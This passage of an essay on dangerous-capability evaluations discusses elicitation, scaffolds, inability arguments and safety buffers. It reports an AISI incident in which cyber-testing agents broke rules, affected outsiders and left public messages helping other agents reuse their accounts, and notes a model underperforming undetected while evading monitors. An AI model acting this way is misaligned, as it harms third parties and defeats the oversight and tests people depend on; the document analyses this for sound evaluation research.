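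Several choices that made the test more realistic also made the incident possible. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work under conditions like a capable human attacker's. With the developers' agreement, it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models with safety training. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and acknowledges that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved.

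In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within its intended scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks may make models more likely to break rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with the correct instructions.

The incident also made the test a less reliable measurement. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used them, so those runs were no longer independent, and a later agent's result could partly reflect an earlier agent's work. An agent might also fail a badly configured task that it could otherwise have solved.

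AISI shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. It stopped related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. It has since been building finer network controls for its cyber ranges, as well as monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and extra checks should confirm that agents can solve each task by the intended route. AISI also planned an independent review by METR and began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

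On 1 October, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published an update on its security changes and the work that remained. Two months later, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported results on Zero Energy. AISI had tightened other controls but again tested with cyber safeguards disabled, which is one of the conditions that help to reveal a model's full ability.

OpenAI has faced similar burdens. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it introduced strict controls on training and evaluations. It later added safeguards for its Astra models and paused any work that did not comply with them.

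Tighter controls can affect the score. An agent without internet access may fail because it lacks a tool that any real attacker could download. The evaluator can install tools beforehand, but then somebody has to predict what the agent will need, and a specialist will probably predict better than a generalist. The score therefore depends partly on expert judgement even when nobody writes guidance for the model, and a report that gives only the final score doesn't show this.

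### Testing on real tasks outside the laboratory

Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should also run open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts a long, messy real-world task and researchers study a few attempts closely instead of scoring hundreds automatically. Benchmarks favour tasks with precise instructions and automatic marking. Benchmark scores can overstate ability because developers can optimise for such tasks, or understate it because evaluators often impose small budgets and short time limits.

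Studying a few runs closely is a good way to examine expert help. A researcher who reads the full record can see where a person stepped in, what they supplied and whether the agent could have continued without them, none of which a pass rate shows. Nobody intended the AISI incident as an open-world evaluation, but it revealed behaviour towards real people that AISI had never seen before and that the range's score was not designed to capture.

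A handful of attempts can show that something is possible, but they give a poor estimate of how often it happens. Researchers also can't measure what a specialist's contribution adds unless they repeat the task without it, which is slow when a single attempt takes days. Tests of dangerous capabilities are even more limited, because nobody can responsibly let an agent attempt a real attack. Evaluators can use harmless tasks that need similar skills, but they have to judge how closely those tasks resemble the dangerous ones.

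## What a test score can support about risk

A developer that releases a model because it did badly in tests is relying on an inability argument, the claim that the model could not cause serious harm even without safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* points out that anyone who uses capability evaluations to show that a system is safe makes this argument, usually without stating it.

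*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how test scores can support a claim about the risk of cyberattacks. It starts with a threat actor, a type of attack and a target, such as a technical non-expert looking for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person's performance to that of the next actor up, a cybersecurity apprentice. To do so, the developer needs test tasks that are good stand-ins for a real attack and must know how well each kind of actor does without the model. The testers must also have tried hard enough to get the model to succeed, so testing without expert help can undermine the argument.

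### When a low score limits the risk

How hard evaluators need to try to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities depends on the attacker. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that a developer can't test a model with real attackers, so it uses a red team to play their part. The red team's result sets an upper limit on what attackers could do only if the team is at least as capable as they are. In Redwood's example, the red team is 100 full-time contractors, who outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and are each probably more skilled.

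Let c(h) be the model's success rate with help h, which could be a prompt, a tool or a specialist's workflow. An actor who can obtain any help in a set A can achieve at most the largest value of c(h) over A. An evaluator who tries all the help in a set E measures the largest value over E. If E contains everything in A, or something at least as good, the actor can't beat the evaluator's result, so a low result is reassuring. If the actor has more effective help that the evaluator never tried, the result sets no limit on the actor's success rate.

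Nobody can try every kind of help, so Redwood instead compares the red team's labour and skill with those of attackers. Its example shows that this comparison can mislead, because a hundred generalists might never write specialist software like Incalmo. The red team also has to match the best attacker rather than the typical one, since one person can publish a good scaffold for everyone to use. Attackers may have months, whereas SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its final report.

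Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation when the threat actor is unsophisticated. For sophisticated actors, they want evaluators to use tools, scaffolds and further training, and to keep revising them until the improvements tail off. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), aims to approximate everything the relevant adversary could get from the model, using a version that rarely refuses and "the best presently-available scaffolds". This wording doesn't cover better scaffolds that experts could still build. Until Singer and colleagues built Incalmo, the best available scaffold for their networks was an expert's prompt, so a test with that prompt would have met the standard.

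Evaluators have some advantages over attackers. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluators can use models without safety training and train a model further for the dangerous task. These advantages disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or somebody steals them. They don't replace expertise, because a model that never refuses may still lack a specialist's workflow. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably do better than amateurs but perhaps not states, whose full abilities are classified. Goemans and colleagues point out that a state might train a model on a private collection of software vulnerabilities.

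### When scaffolds improve after release

The help available to attackers grows after a model is released, but the test result stays the same. Redwood therefore limits its argument to a fixed deployment, in which neither the model nor the tools around it change. A developer probably can't assemble a red team that can substitute for the whole machine-learning research community.

Redwood proposes repeating the evaluation as scaffolds improve. The red team can read the same published research as a lone attacker, so it can stay ahead. But the developer must also be able to act on a worse result. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. The developer can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the original test of such a model has to allow for scaffolds that nobody has written yet.

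Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators watch benchmark leaderboards and developer communities for new techniques. Evaluators would find a published Skill this way, but not the private tools of a group with good reason to hide them.

Frequent retesting can also make evaluations less thorough. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since replaced, a finding of low capability held only "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The policy required a new assessment after six months' worth of such advances, which Anthropic counted in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them. The interval was originally three months. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had led teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones. Expert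 help takes time to prepare, so teams on a hurried schedule are likely to leave it out.

### Showing that an ability is present or absent

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can show that a model has an ability but can't show that it lacks one. When a model fails a task, the cause might be a lack of ability, a poor prompt or a missing tool, and testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out its full ability. Their main example is the sharp rise in scores under Project Naptime's better test conditions. They add that a model with only part of a skill might learn the rest from material it reads during the task. Expert-written instructions are one example of such material.

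*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) tested several techniques for recovering abilities that the researchers had hidden in models. Prompting recovered the abilities on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task only further training recovered the best-hidden abilities.

People who rely on evaluations for safety decisions have replied that they don't need certainty. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* grants that a test gives a lower bound but objects that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". A developer can do this by adding a safety buffer, a cautious estimate of how far the score would rise with better elicitation. A forum reply in *Why are you sure that effective "evals" can exist even in principle?* proposes that evaluators forecast a 95% range for what a model could do with better elicitation, and treat the model differently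 if the top of that range crosses the threshold.

The size of the buffer is hard to choose. Suppose a developer's threshold is a 50% success rate and the model scores 30%. With a buffer equal to the average gain from Skills in *SkillsBench*, the model would stay just below the threshold, at about 47%. With a buffer equal to the gain from Incalmo, even a model that scored zero would cross it. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer. The company dropped it in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer needed, and replaced it with a more general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries. Evaluators who include expert help in the test have less to guess, so they can justify a smaller buffer.

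Another reply is to act cautiously when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic has done the same, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* acknowledges that the company's own uncertainty was a weak argument for action by the rest of the industry. The rule also works only if the developer notices that the result is in doubt. The AI Security Institute advises that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach a threshold, but an evaluator who has never tried expert help may not know how close the model is.

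OpenAI also says that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that good results on them do not establish that it has. This seems to be the reverse of the asymmetry Barnett and Thiergart describe, but the two claims are compatible because they concern different steps in the reasoning. OpenAI is describing tests that are easier than the real task, so a model could pass them and still be unable to cause harm. A failure on such a test is informative if the testers have drawn out the model's ability, which Barnett and Thiergart doubt, and if the real task requires the ability tested. If an attacker could reach the same goal another way, a failure would rule out very little.

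Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that developers publish several assumptions, including that elicitation was adequate, and defend them before outside experts. Development of high-risk systems would stop unless the assumptions very probably held. Barnett and Thiergart believe that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified, so this rule could halt much work, and a developer that trusts its evaluations would resist it. Disclosure is useful even without this rule, because a developer would have to explain why a test without expert help was enough for the actor in question.

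Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about misuse than about models that act on their own. For misuse, evaluators need to find only what human attackers could find. Matching the attacker's expertise is not enough for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human had discovered or deliberately underperform in tests. Redwood judged in its post that models at the time were not capable of targeted underperformance, but GPT-6 Astra has since underperformed undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors.

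### Whether expert help makes a test overstate risk

The opposite worry is that expert help makes a model look more dangerous than it is. This objection has several versions, and each requires a different comparison.

Expert help may raise a score because it contains the answer. The expert's text might give away the solution, which evaluators can check by testing the model on new tasks, or the expert's software might complete most of the task itself. Evaluators can test the software by running it with a much weaker model or no model. If the results barely change, the original score is weak evidence of the stronger model's ability.

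Such a score still applies to an attacker who has the software, but it overstates the risk that the model adds. If a hypothetical team could break into 30 of 40 test networks with its own software alone, and 37 with the software and a model, the score would be 37, but the model would have added only 7 networks.

A second version of the objection is that a beginner would not have the expert's help. This is a good objection to using an expert-assisted score as an estimate for beginners. The relevant comparison is between beginners who have the model and whatever else they could realistically obtain, and similar beginners who have the same resources without the model. The Active Site trial made this kind of comparison, with the internet as the other resource. Specialists publish many of their tools and instructions, so evaluators have to check what beginners can obtain instead of assuming they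 have no help.

The date of the baseline also matters. OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical risk covers models that give novices meaningful help relative to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives, as an example baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date prevents gradual progress from hiding a large change. Suppose 5% of beginners would succeed at some task with 2021 tools, 12% with today's models and 15% with a new one. The new model raises the success rate by 3 percentage points over today's models but by 10 over the 2021 baseline. A trial held now can't easily measure the larger figure, because its control group uses today's internet.

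The third version is that an expert who could write the scaffolding wouldn't need the model. Barnett and Thiergart accept that sophisticated actors may find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to elicit abilities from an AI system. They make exceptions for models that can do something new and for models that save enough money or labour to justify the effort. Even a model that performs below human level could make attacks possible on an unprecedented scale.

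To test this objection, researchers would compare the same experts with and without the model, letting them keep their usual tools. They would need to record time and cost as well as success. Suppose a team succeeds against nine targets in ten either way, but takes 40 hours per target without the model and one hour with it. A trial that recorded only success would show no uplift, even though the model would let the team attempt 40 times as many targets in the same working time.

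### How scaffold effects compare with new models

Some researchers consider this a minor issue because the next model usually improves on the current one by much more than a better scaffold would. Developers now train models extensively on tasks such as coding, which may bring out much of the ability that scaffolds used to add. Barnett and Thiergart also think future models may depend less on scaffolds and specialised tools, though they call this prediction very uncertain.

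The cyber results, such as the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range, offer some support for this view. METR's finding that commercial harnesses had no clear advantage over its own software is also consistent with it, but those harnesses contain no specialist knowledge of the test tasks. Expert help can matter more than a commercial harness, as in *SkillsBench*, where a weaker model with Skills outscored every model without them.

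Even if new models raise scores more than scaffolds do, evaluators may not be able to ignore scaffolds, because a release decision concerns the current model and the next one will have its own tests. Suppose an expert-written scaffold raises a model's score by as much as six months of progress would. If the model scores five months below a threshold without the scaffold, it is already above the threshold when an attacker uses one. If it scores two years below, the scaffold doesn't change the decision. The decision depends on the size of the scaffold's effect relative to the remaining margin, and a test without the scaffold measures only the margin.

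A temporary effect can also serve as a warning. AISI suggests that elicitation experiments could be a cheap way to forecast future model capabilities. The Equifax results with Incalmo fit this idea, but one case can't show how reliable such forecasts are or how far ahead they remain accurate.

### What was measured, and what it supports

Many of these disagreements come from using one score to support several different claims. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading evaluations as biologists read experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that measurement supports. Batalis, a biochemist who writes with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a treatment that leaves cells with less of a protein. The cells may be making less of it or breaking it down faster, and measuring the amount isn't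 enough to tell which.

Someone who can pick the capital of Laos from four options may not be able to recall it unaided. Likewise, spotting errors added to a published laboratory protocol does not show that a model can help someone work out why an experiment failed. Both results can be valid without supporting the broader claim.

For expert help, Batalis's questions separate statements about a model, a model with specialist tools, and a person who has both.

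| Claim | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| This model is better at the task than that one | Each model's score with the same ordinary tools | The other model's score |
| Specialist tools make this model more capable | The model's score with the tools | The same model on the same tasks without them |
| This model makes a person with specialist tools more dangerous | The person's results with the tools and the model | Similar people with the same tools but no model |

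A result from one row can't substitute for a result from another. A large gain from specialist tools doesn't show that the model helps a person who already has those tools. If a person with a model and a person without one perform similarly, that doesn't necessarily mean the model is weak, because both people may be experts or the one with the model may not know how to use it.

OpenAI's risk tiers involve different kinds of claims, which need different evidence. Its top cyber tier can apply to "a tool-augmented model" that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, so a low score for a model without specialist tools is weak evidence that it falls short of that tier. Its middle biology tier concerns what a model enables a novice to do. The most direct evidence for this would come from testing novices, and further evidence is needed to link a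 model's score on written questions to what novices can do with its help.
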